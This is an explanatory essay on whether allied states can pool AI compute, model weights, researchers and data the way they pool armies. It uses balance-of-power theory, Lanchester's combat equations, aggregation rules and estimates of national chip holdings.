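# Can Allied States Pool Their AI Capabilities the Way They Pool Armies?

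## Balancing by alliance, and what AI capability consists of

A state that faces a stronger rival can build up its own strength (internal balancing) or join forces with other states (external balancing). Both terms come from Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave the idea of a balance of power its best-known modern form. Armies suit external balancing fairly well, because planners can add up the troops, tanks and ships of several countries. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a source of economic and military strength too, but this strength consists of chips, trained software and a small number of skilled people, and private companies own or employ most of them. It is not obvious that allies can combine these resources in the same way.

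### How states balance

Waltz began from the premise that no authority above states could enforce their promises or protect the weak. Each state has to look after its own survival, and its safety depends on how strong it is compared with others. A country whose army stays the same size is less safe once its neighbour's army has doubled. So when one state pulls ahead, Waltz expected the rest to work against its lead, even if none of them valued balance for its own sake. He counted economic growth, larger armed forces and cleverer strategy as internal balancing, and enlarging one's own alliance or shrinking the opponent's as external balancing.

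A weaker state can instead bandwagon, which means siding with the strongest power in the hope of protection or a share of the gains. Waltz thought that states that are free to choose would rather "flock to the weaker side", because the stronger side is the one that can threaten them. A modest contributor also has more say in a coalition that needs its help. Stephen Walt, another American scholar, revised the theory in the 1980s, arguing that states balance against threats, which depend on a rival's nearness, offensive weapons and apparent intentions as well as its total power. On that view, a country can join the most powerful state in the world and still be balancing if it feels more threatened by another state.

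An alliance is normally a quicker answer to a rival's growth than building new forces, because the ally's forces already exist, whereas new ships and trained crews take years. Kimball (2009), in *Explaining the Relationship between Foreign Policy Substitution & the Distributional Dilemma*, used this idea to explain how leaders divide money between defence and social spending. She assumed that investment in arms yields nothing until the next period, while an alliance frees resources sooner, though not at once. She used statistics to test other claims, so the speed of alliances is a plausible assumption in her work rather than a finding.

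Although alliances are faster, they have political drawbacks. *Arms versus allies* (Morrow 2009, first published in 1993) compares these with the drawbacks of building arms. Arms take economic resources away from civilian use, while an alliance requires a government to give up interests that conflict with its ally's. Either can stir up opposition at home.

Governments seem to treat a dependable ally's army as a partial replacement for their own. DiGiuseppe and Poast (2016), in *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, examined military spending and defence pacts between 1950 and 2001. States with a democratic ally spent less on their armed forces, but states with a non-democratic ally did not. DiGiuseppe and Poast point out that the replacement is only partial because an ally needs time to mobilise and may not come at all. A state still wants enough strength of its own to hold out in the meantime.

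Delay can also come earlier, between the decision to ally and the point when the alliance has any value. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, count the creation or expansion of an alliance among the largest power shifts in world politics. When they wrote, NATO gave each member the combined defensive strength of 30 countries. But in their mathematical model, prospective allies may have to wait for this strength after agreeing to ally. Two of them face a common enemy over many rounds, and each attempt to put the alliance into force takes resources and succeeds with probability *r*. If they try in every round, the average wait is 1/*r* rounds, which is two rounds when *r* is one half and ten when *r* is one tenth. Incompatible equipment and command structures are one cause of a low *r*, and they helped to slow NATO's enlargement in the 1990s.

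A rival that sees an alliance coming may attack before it takes effect, or may accept it in return for concessions, as the Soviet Union did in 1990 when it accepted a united Germany in NATO and received large loans. Benson and Smith found that a big, fast shift in power is the hardest to settle with concessions. Such a shift is also hard to prevent by force, because the rival's chance to attack ends early. An alliance therefore keeps its advantage over arming when the members' forces are ready and can work together, but loses much of it when the members must first rebuild them.

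Another doubt about external balancing comes from some defenders of Waltz's theory, who find almost no firm peacetime coalitions among great powers since 1816. On their reading, great powers armed themselves, copied their rivals' military innovations and distrusted their allies. A state that can match its rival alone can choose this course. For a state that cannot, internal balancing may be more reliable in principle than alliances but still not be enough.

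### What AI capability is made of

The debate on AI concerns the same gap between what a country can do alone and what its rivals can do. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is a study of national AI strategies by Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. It lists American and Chinese dominance of investment, data, the best models and computing power among the constraints on such strategies, and adds trust, infrastructure, energy, industry and talent as supporting factors. For pooling, the list can be reduced to four ingredients: compute, model weights, researchers and data. Money and electricity also matter a great deal, but as means of paying for these ingredients or running them.

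Compute is the processing power of AI chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. It is a physical resource. Each chip is located in a particular country, draws power from that country's grid, and cannot take on a second task while the first is using its full capacity.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model and, in Chatham House's definition, determine how it behaves. They are stored as a computer file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can copy the model and run it. Models whose weights are published for anyone to download are called open-weight models, and they include those of the Chinese company DeepSeek and the Llama models of the American company Meta. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Chatham House judges that middle powers are significantly better off relying on foreign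 open models than on closed ones, though it still counts this as dependence. A foreign government can cut off a paid service overnight, but it cannot easily recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. It may still be able to stop the next version from being released.

A frontier model is one at or near the best that exists at the time. It may be ordinary a year later, so a coalition that sets out to build one has to match or come close to the best models that will exist when it finishes.

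Compute is needed both for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which is the use of the finished model. To make a translation app, for example, a company trains a model on millions of sentences paired with good translations. A computer compares the model's attempts with the right answers and adjusts the model's weights a little each time, until errors become rare. Training ends before the app reaches anyone's phone. When a traveller in Seoul later uses the app to read a menu in English, chips perform inference by applying the weights without changing them.

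A single training run for a frontier model occupies a huge number of chips for weeks or months, and those chips must constantly exchange results. Inference consists of separate, mostly unrelated requests, so different data centres can handle different users. The amount of inference a country needs grows with the number of people and programs using the model. A government that obtained the weights of an excellent model but had few chips could serve its intelligence agency and perhaps a few laboratories, but not its whole economy.

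Researchers decide what to train and how, and work out why a training run failed. Some of what they know is in published papers, but much of it is in a team's habits or in methods their employer keeps secret. Data are the examples a model learns from. They include public text and computer code, but also hospital scans, machine readings and other records that their owners guard. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study by a Washington research institute, describes data from Japanese factory floors as a strategic asset that others could not easily reproduce.

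### Two coalitions, two rivals

States could combine these ingredients in two different groupings. In a US-led pool, allies would add their resources to those of the United States to balance against China. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, argues that the United States needs its allies' help because nobody can be sure whether it or China will be first to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Forethought says allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should therefore ask for continued access to frontier AI and new military technology in return for their help. It admits that the hard part is making sure they receive these, since it is unclear what Britain could do if the United States withheld them.

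Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for minerals, chips, compute and models, already gives this coalition a framework of sorts. According to Brookings, it had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Joining the country with the strongest AI industry looks like bandwagoning by Waltz's measure of power, but it is balancing by Walt's measure of threat, at least for a government that fears Beijing more than it fears Washington.

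The other grouping is a pool of middle powers, meaning states with real AI resources but too few to stay at the frontier alone. It would exclude the United States and China and balance against both. This balancing would be unusual because many of the likely members are American allies, who worry about dependence but do not expect an American attack. Gideon Rachman's column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), published in November after the presidents of the United States, China and Russia had met in Shenzhen, says that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Cybersecurity is one source of the worry. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger together.

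Analysts disagree about how much such a pool should attempt. Brookings recommends a modest effort, mostly in robotics and industry, that would preserve enough capacity and bargaining power to keep dependence from turning into subordination. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in an interview that Reed wrote up that allied democracies should build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the more than $700 billion in capital investments that Brookings expects five American companies to make in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure.

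Yet Leicht places the emphasis elsewhere in *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), which argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in integrating frontier AI into their governments and economies. A country that follows this advice needs access to good models more than it needs to build them. Chatham House's options for middle powers include specialising in one part of the AI supply chain and aligning with one of the two superpowers, neither of which requires a jointly built model.

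The two coalitions compete for some of the same members, especially Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings recommends that they work inside Pax Silica where interests converge and build separate capacity alongside it. The United States may object to this. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter under which Pax Silica signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft does not mention China, and Brookings reads the wording as broad enough to cover a middle-power project. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

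### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until 2026 a government could treat pooling as an academic question, because its citizens could buy access to the best American models like anyone else. That changed in June, when the US government briefly suspended foreign access to two of the most advanced models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie paper (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), treats the episode as a reminder of how far other countries depend on decisions in Washington. The paper sorts possible futures by how fast the frontier moves and by the "frontier premium", which is how far the best models lead open-source and other cheap alternatives. Fast progress with a large lead produces Chokepoint World, in which one company or a handful has systems that nobody can easily copy, the laboratories learn to block distillation (training a weaker model on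 a stronger one's answers), and the United States has both the means and the motive to ration access. The other combinations of speed and lead produce Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

What a coalition would gain depends on the size of the lead and the speed of progress. If the lead is small, its members can download a model nearly as good as the best. Brookings observes that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models already cost very little to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. If the lead is large, having their own frontier model is worth far more to the allies. Speed then determines whether they can get one in time. Allies who spend three years agreeing on sites, shares and staff will miss three years of progress, which may be most of the progress that matters if AI is advancing quickly.

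Winter-Levy and his co-authors add that the variables are not independent, because progress driven by ever more compute may be fast and also favour whoever leads. If so, middle powers would most want their own frontier model when it would be hardest for them to build one. The paper's safest recommendation is therefore to find leverage at a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few firms or states control. The three judge such leverage valuable in almost every future.

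Whether pooling can do better depends on which ingredient of AI capability the allies pool. The answers to four questions about each ingredient show how they differ.

1. Can allies move it, or join it up where it stands? An army can march to the front. A data centre stays where it is, so its owners have to link it to others or send it work.
2. Who controls it? A defence ministry commands its own troops, but a government that promises compute or weights to an ally may be promising the property of a company, and sometimes of a company based in a third country.
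3. How fast can allies combine it? This is the *r* of Benson and Smith's model. If joining takes longer than building alone, external balancing has lost its usual advantage.
4. Can an ally withdraw it? Troops can go home, and a supplier can switch off a service. A copied file is much harder to take back, which makes it more useful to the ally who receives it and riskier for the one who hands it over.

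## When allied strength adds up and when it does not

The four questions concern whether allies can bring an ingredient together at all. How much they gain also depends on the aggregation rule, which is how their separate contributions produce a joint result. Three countries with ten warships apiece together have thirty, but three countries whose rockets can each fly a third of the way to the Moon cannot get there by launching all three. Scholars of war have long studied capability aggregation, the combining of allies' strengths into one usable total, and most of their tools also work for AI.

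### Counting allied power

The simplest way to measure allied strength is to give each state a score and add up the scores on each side. The usual score is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* dataset, which covers 1816 to 2022. Its six components are total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. Singer (1988) explains in *Reconstructing the Correlates of War Dataset on Material Capabilities of States, 1816–1985* that these represent demographic, industrial and military strength.

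Researchers divide a state's figure for each component by the world total, then average the six shares. For example, a state might have 6% of the world's people, 9% of its city dwellers, 12% of its steel, 9% of its energy use, 3% of its soldiers and 9% of its military spending. Its score would be 8%, or 0.08. If its ally scored 0.05, their combined score would be 0.13.

Shares are easy to add, but the total is only as accurate as the figures behind it. One mistyped entry put Russia's army in 2000 at about fifteen times its true size, which roughly doubled Russia's score until Correlates of War corrected it from 0.11 to 0.05. The components also reflect an industrial age, so a data centre full of AI chips would hardly register in the index except through the energy it consumes.

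Michael Beckley, an American political scientist, raised a deeper objection in *The Power of Nations* (2018). Both CINC and gross domestic product (GDP) count what a country has without subtracting what it must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people, so they exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries. Suppose one state has 100 million people who each produce five units a year and consume four, while another has 50 million who each produce eight and consume four. The first state produces more, 500 million units against 400 million, but it has only 100 million left for competing with other states, while the second has 200 million. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War even though China had the larger economy. Beckley's rough measure is GDP multiplied by GDP per person, which favours countries that are both large and productive.

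His criticism matters a great deal for coalitions, because an ally can contribute only what it has to spare. Even if the total is correct, the allies may not be able to use that strength together.

### Fighting together and fighting apart

Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published a formula in 1916 that shows how much joining forces can matter. He imagined two armies, Red and Green, whose soldiers aim at one another. Let *R* and *G* be the numbers still fighting. Let *a* be the number of enemies that one Red soldier puts out of action in a unit of time, and *b* the number for one Green soldier. Each army then shrinks at a rate that depends on the size of the other, as *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) sets out:

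*R*′ = −*bG* and *G*′ = −*aR*

Multiplying the equation for Red by *aR* gives *aRR*′ = −*abRG*. Multiplying the equation for Green by *bG* gives *bGG*′ = −*abRG*. The right-hand sides are the same, so *aRR*′ = *bGG*′. Now *RR*′ is half the rate at which *R*² changes, and *GG*′ is half the rate at which *G*² changes. This means that *aR*² and *bG*² always fall at the same rate, and the difference between them stays the same throughout the battle:

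*aR*² − *bG*² = constant

If the constant is positive, Green runs out of soldiers first and Red wins. An army's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its soldiers multiplied by the square of their number. Numbers count twice because a larger army does more damage and has more soldiers to lose. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that an army facing one twice its size needs soldiers more than four times as effective to win, since at exactly four times the two armies wipe each other out.

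Three allies might have 40, 35 and 30 thousand soldiers and face a rival with 100 thousand equally good ones. If the rival fights them one at a time, it has about 92 thousand soldiers left after the first battle, 85 thousand after the second and 79 thousand after the third. With soldiers counted in thousands, the squares of the allies' army sizes are 1,600, 1,225 and 900, which add up to 3,725 against the rival's 10,000. If the same soldiers join before the battle, they form an army of 105 thousand. The square of 105 is 11,025, which exceeds the rival's 10,000, so the allies win with about 32 thousand soldiers left.

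The advantage of joining depends on how the armies fight. Gunners who fire into an area without aiming at individuals hit more people when the area is more crowded, so each side's losses depend on the size of both armies: *R*′ = −*bRG* and *G*′ = −*aRG*. Similar steps show that *aR* − *bG* is constant, with no squared terms. Under this linear law, the allies would finish with 5 thousand soldiers whether they fought together or in turn. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the square law to direct fire and the linear law to ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire. It also notes that the equations describe two isolated forces without reinforcements.

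*Lanchester combat models*, a survey, lists studies in which researchers fitted the equations to the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. None of the basic laws stands out as the right one. The square law cannot forecast who will win, so it is best used to illustrate why concentrating forces can matter.

Joining forces usually wastes some effort too. Suppose the allies use only a share *e* of their 105 thousand soldiers, while the rest stand idle or get in the way. To match the rival's 100 thousand, *e* must be at least 95.2%. If the allies waste a tenth of their soldiers, they field the equivalent of 94.5 thousand and lose, and the rival has about 33 thousand left. If every soldier takes part but shoots less effectively, the allies need to keep only 90.7% of their normal effectiveness, because the formula squares the number of soldiers but not their quality. Friction is most dangerous for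 a coalition that only just outnumbers its rival. A coalition of 150 thousand could waste a third of its soldiers and still match the rival.

### Sum, best shot and weakest link

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good, such as defence, is the sum of what everyone contributes. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the American economist Jack Hirshleifer added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the result equals the smallest contribution. His example was a low island where each landowner builds the dyke along his own land, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, the result equals the largest contribution. If several batteries fire at a single missile heading for a city, only the best shot counts, because a second hit gives the city no more protection.

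The same three allies come out very differently under these rules, and so does the value of a fourth ally with a contribution of 10:

| Rule | Joint result | Allies of 40, 35 and 30 | With a fourth ally of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | All contributions added | 105 | 115 |
| Best-shot | The largest contribution | 40 | 40 |
| Weakest-link | The smallest contribution | 30 | 10 |

A small new member helps under the sum, makes no difference under best-shot and does harm under weakest-link. An extra 5 units raise the sum wherever the allies spend them, but under best-shot they should go to the ally that already has 40, and under weakest-link to the one that has 30. In theory, free-riding, or leaving the work to others, should be greatest under best-shot and least under weakest-link. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best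 Shot Models of Public Goods*.

Many cases fall between the extremes. Cornes (2007) calls a case "weaker-link" if every contribution counts but smaller ones count more, and "better-shot" if larger ones count more. Lanchester's allies are an example of the latter when they fight in turn. The square root of 3,725 is about 61, so together they do as much damage as a single army of 61 thousand, which is more than the strongest ally's 40 thousand but much less than the sum of 105 thousand. Allies can therefore move from one rule to another by changing how they cooperate, even if their armies stay the same size.

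### How real coalitions have fought

Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2022), in *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions*, examined 492 major battles in 62 wars between 1900 and 2003. Nearly a quarter of the 984 sides were battlefield coalitions, meaning forces from different political communities that fought side by side. These coalitions won almost 54% of their battles, while forces without partners won 45%. These are raw rates, so some of the difference may come from greater numbers, or from governments' willingness to join a side that already looked likely to win.

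Experience fighting together made a larger difference. Coalitions in which at least two members had recently fought a major battle together won nearly 60% of the time. Those without such experience won 40% of the time, less often than forces that fought alone. Coalitions that included American forces and coalitions made up only of democracies were exceptions. Both kinds won much more often than they lost, whether or not their members had fought together before. They made up about a third and a fifth of the coalitions, respectively.

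Cappella Zielinski and Grauer blame much of the trouble on disputes over command, citing the British and French armies of 1914. The two had similar troops and had held military consultations for years. But Britain had few reinforcements and wanted to preserve its small army, so Lord Kitchener, the war secretary, told its commander, Sir John French, that his command was "entirely an independent one". Joseph Joffre, the French commander-in-chief, believed he had authority over both armies. Their argument about where the British should stand delayed the offensive on the Marne and gave the Germans more time to prepare defences. Sir John then accepted Joffre's command for the battle, which went well, but took back his independence afterwards.

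Some coalitions put one person in command of everyone. In *Successful Military Coalitions*, a conference paper that preceded his article *Centralized command and coalition victory* (2020), Morey (2018) asked whether this helps. He compared 188 sides in wars since 1816 and sorted the coalitions by command structure. Members with independent commands agree on a plan and then run their own forces. Under a joint command, a committee of commanders makes decisions during the war. Under a unified command, one general directs all the forces, as Eisenhower did in western Europe in the Second World War.

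Morey's statistical model took account of who attacked first, the two sides' summed CINC scores, and the number of states and democracies on each side. These are the chances of victory it predicted:

| Command structure | Predicted chance of victory |
|---|---|
| No coalition | 21% |
| Independent commands | 33% |
| Joint command | 49% |
| Unified command | 63% |

The steps look regular partly because Morey's main model assumed they were the same size. Morey cautions that he could not reliably tell neighbouring types apart, although the gap between no coalition and a unified command was too large to attribute to chance. Only three of the 30 coalitions he lists had independent commands. With one exception, he also recorded each coalition at its most integrated, which may make unified commands look more effective than they were, because a coalition that loses quickly has little time to appoint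 a supreme commander. His results support the value of central command, but the percentages are rough.

More surprisingly, the ratio of the two sides' summed CINC scores was not statistically significant at the usual level. Morey points out that adding the scores assumes allies combine their forces perfectly and send all of them, and he doubts both assumptions. States often fight far from home and can bring only part of their strength.

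A unified command does not remove national restrictions. General Wesley Clark commanded NATO's air campaign against Serbia in 1999, but some governments would not let their pilots attack targets in cities or fly over certain parts of the country. National commanders sometimes refused orders that went beyond their own rules. Differences in language and equipment also reduce allies' combined strength. Too few officers in the First World War spoke both French and English, so liaison between the two armies was slow. In the Austro-Prussian war of 1866, troops fired on allied cavalry from Hesse-Cassel because its uniforms resembled Prussian ones.

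Allies may also hold back effort. Kenkel and Ramsay (2025) conclude in *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* that a coalition's power is not the sum of its members' power, because partners free-ride and compete with one another. In the mathematical model in *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026), increasing a coalition's size or capability can make it better or worse at deterring a challenger, depending on how far one great power dominates the coalition.

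The strength of allied armies has never added up perfectly, so it would be wrong to expect that of AI. AI projects have similar frictions. Allies must decide who chooses what the shared chips will train, whether a member may forbid certain uses, and how to make different chips and software work together.

### Training: best-shot, unless the inputs come first

Suppose the 40, 35 and 30 are now amounts of compute, and each ally trains its own model. The coalition's best model is the one trained with 40 units, and owning two weaker ones does not improve it. Developers can sometimes average the weights of models that descend from a common parent, but unrelated models store what they have learned in different arrangements, so averaging their weights usually ruins both. If the allies compare only finished models, training follows the best-shot rule.

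If the allies merge their chips before training begins, the run has up to 105 units, more than two and a half times what the strongest ally could use alone. Training therefore behaves like a sum for inputs such as chips and like best-shot for outputs such as finished models. To match a rival's run of 100 units, the coalition must again meet the 95% requirement. Falling short matters less than in battle because a model's ability rises slowly with compute. A run with 94.5 effective units should produce a slightly weaker model, whereas an army of that size loses everything in Lanchester's model of combat.

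This makes merging more valuable to a middle-power pool than to a US-led one. In the example, a middle-power pool would multiply its largest run by 2.6. If the same three allies joined a leader with 300 units, the largest run would grow by 35%, from 300 to 405. Without a merger, the leader's model would still be the best in its coalition, and the allies' own models would add almost nothing to the frontier.

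Allies with different strengths can sometimes do more together than the sum of what each could do alone. Training needs both compute and skilled researchers, and a surplus of one cannot fully replace the other. If one country has enough chips for 40 units of work but enough researchers for only 10, and its neighbour has the reverse, each can do 10 units alone, for a total of 20. Together they have enough of both to do 50. The weakest-link rule applies here to the ingredients of a project, and the coalition gains because each member makes up for the other's shortage. But this works only if the researchers have access to the chips.

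The main objection to treating finished models as a best-shot case is that a team of models can outperform its best member. If three models each answer 70% of questions correctly and make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote among them is right 78% of the time. If someone can check the answers, as a computer can check a mathematical proof, only one model needs to be right, and the team's success rate rises to 97%. Models can also specialise. If one scores 90% in chemistry and 60% in law, and another has the opposite scores, each averages 75% across the two subjects. The pair scores 90% if a program sends each question to the better model.

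Experiments partly support this. Junlin Wang and colleagues, in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), built a layered team of open-weight models that outscored GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, on a test of how well models follow instructions. But weak members can make a coalition's team worse. In a majority vote between one model that is right 90% of the time and two that are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. Models trained on much the same text also tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote cannot correct. Wenzhe Li and colleagues, in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), scored higher than such a mixed team on the same test by combining repeated answers from the single best model.

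A rival with a stronger model can also run a team of copies and keep its lead. Teams move finished models from pure best-shot towards Cornes's better-shot, where weaker contributions add something to the result. Allies gain most when their models have different strengths or when checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

### Inference: close to a sum

Inference capacity adds up more like troop numbers. Data centres that can answer 40, 35 and 30 million separate requests a day can answer 105 million between them. Distant allies may even gain more than the sum of their capacities, because demand in Europe is low while Korea is at work. European chips that would otherwise sit idle at night can serve Korean users, and Korean chips can do the same for Europe.

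But Beckley's distinction between gross and net resources still applies. If the three countries' own users already need 35, 30 and 25 million requests a day, the coalition has only 15 million left to share. Adding up requests also makes sense only if every data centre runs models of similar quality, because a million answers from a poor model may be worth less than a thousand from a good one.

More inference can make up for a weaker model in some tasks. A model that solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. The extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of finding the right solution and someone can recognise it. Repeated attempts therefore work well for finding a proof or a software fault, but poorly for giving political advice that nobody can test.

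Allies can pool inference without training a model jointly. The most capable member could train the best model it can, then share the weights to run on everyone's chips. In the example, that gives the coalition a 40-unit model and 105 units of inference. A US-led pool would benefit most, because its best member is already at the frontier, but only if the United States and the company that owns the model agree to share it.

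### Cyber defence: a mixture of rules

The weakest-link rule applies when several countries hold copies of a model's weights, because a thief needs to steal only one copy. The model is less safe than it would be at the least secure site alone, since every other site adds another chance of theft. If three sites each have an independent 90% chance of keeping an intruder out, the chance that all three succeed is only 73%. Adding a fourth site lowers it to 66%. Shared networks have the same weakness when someone who breaks into one member's computers can move freely into the rest.

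Allies can weaken the rule by dividing their networks into compartments, so that a break-in at one ministry does not expose the others. They can also keep the model weights at a few well-protected sites and let other members send requests, though those members depend on whoever runs the sites.

Other parts of cyber defence combine allies' strength differently. When allies search software for flaws, their efforts nearly add up, since three teams can examine three times as much code if they do not repeat one another's work. Discovery is best-shot, because once one team has found a flaw and written a repair, everyone can copy it. Chatham House's view that middle powers are stronger together fits finding flaws and writing repairs well. Installing the repairs is again a weakest-link problem, because a shared network remains open to attack until its slowest member has updated its computers.

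## Allied compute: how much there is and who owns it

Compute is the easiest ingredient of AI capability to count, because most of it comes from a few types of chip that a handful of companies sell. The usual unit is the H100 equivalent, the processing power of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, compares chips by how many 8-bit calculations each can do at peak speed. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100 equivalents.

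Peak speed leaves out a chip's memory and its links to other chips, which matter a lot for running finished models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit calculations grew only 2.6-fold. H100 equivalents are good enough for comparing countries but a poor guide to how many people a data centre can serve.

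### Counting the chips

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, proposed that middle powers build frontier models together. Their memo, whose lead drafter works at Oxford, contains these figures for October 2025:

| | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 |
| China | 231,000 |
| G7 without the United States | 79,000 |

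If the other six G7 members (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) added all their compute to a US-led pool, it would grow by only about 7% (79,000 ÷ 1,079,000). A pool of their own would have only about a third as much compute as China, which ranks second to the US (79,000 ÷ 231,000).

The numbers come from Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters, which are groups of AI chips that work as one installation. Epoch records each cluster's owner, location, chips and starting date as far as public reports allow. Many owners publish nothing, so the list is incomplete. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimated in *GPU Clusters* that it covered only 10–20% of the world's total in March 2025, although they believed the distribution was broadly representative. They also removed the names of Chinese systems and rounded their specifications. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese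 figures as lower bounds.

Epoch AI has since retired the list, and its newer estimates, based on chip sales instead of press reports, are much higher. It estimates that roughly 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. The three figures in the *Blueprint* add up to less than 1.4 million.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, as of October 2026, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. Epoch can track the chips through customs records because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most cross a border on the way to their users.

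Epoch's summary does not divide the 18% between likely allies and everyone else. It includes the Gulf states, Malaysia and India as well as Europe, Japan and South Korea. But it does set an upper limit, and the two sums can be worked again with different assumptions about who joins:

| Allied compute | Addition to a US-led pool | Compared with China |
|---|---|---|
| Six other G7 members, October 2025 | 7% | 34% |
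| Half of the 18% | 12.5% | 90% |
| All of the 18% | 25% | 180% |

The allies add modestly to American compute in every row. How they compare with China is far less certain, partly because of smuggling. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. If the rest of China's compute is held constant, the full range puts its total between 1.6 and 2.9 million. Half of the 18% would be about 1.8 million, so a middle-power pool of that size could be slightly ahead of China or well behind it.

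Customs records can reveal some chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Other evidence suggests that allied compute is thinly spread. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), another Carnegie paper, found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than the one at New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. It found no major operating site in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Public reports miss small and secret sites, so these countries certainly have some chips, but probably few large groups of them. China has a similar weakness. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang,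 2026) reports that China had three of the 60 or so largest sites in July 2026, counting those still under construction.

The American share is also rising. The United States accounted for 78% of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China had about 18% of the chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips.

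Such counts go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock is growing at that rate, a country that buys nothing for a year loses 60% of its share. The United States would add another 7% about every month, as much as all its G7 partners contribute in the first count.

### Jupiter and Noetra

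Germany's Jupiter, a supercomputer already running at the Jülich research centre, has 24,000 Nvidia GH200 GPUs. Each is roughly as powerful as an H100, so Jupiter alone would make up 30% of the *Blueprint*'s figure for six countries. The European Union, the German government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid for it. Scientists apply for time on Jupiter to model the climate, simulate materials or train AI. A coalition that wanted the whole machine for several months would have to turn these scientists away.

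Jupiter is small compared with American clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the older Epoch list, lists xAI's Colossus as the largest in March 2025, with 200,000 chips. It used about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households.

Japan plans a data centre closer to that size. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it would work with a Japanese company, Noetra, to build one with 27,500 of its new Rubin GPUs and a capacity of 140 megawatts. By NVIDIA's specifications, a Rubin GPU does 8-bit calculations at least eight times as fast as an H100. The data centre would therefore match around 220,000 H100s, nearly three times the *Blueprint*'s total for all six countries. That would be only about 1% of the compute that the world had bought by the end of 2025.

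Noetra is a private company, but the state plays a large part in it. Its launch announcement lists 44 investors, led by Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, and describes a model for robots and other machines. The cluster will serve a one-trillion-yen programme of Japan's economy ministry, with 387.3 billion yen for the first year. *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC, calls the result "a sovereignty built on dependence". The owners, the site and the subsidy are Japanese, but the chips come from an American supplier.

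### Whose compute is it?

"Germany's compute" may mean the compute on German soil, the compute that German companies own, or the compute that the German government can command, and these amounts can differ widely. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, examined a similar problem across the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished services. They linked companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but found only one position on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, they linked its companies to one position and found four on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link establishes government control.

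The customs data measure compute by the country where it is located. Epoch AI estimates who owns it by dividing chip sales among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Google's own TPU chips account for nearly 4 million of these. Google's total is more than four times what the *Blueprint* counted for the entire United States. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's total, not counting smuggled chips or those they rent abroad.

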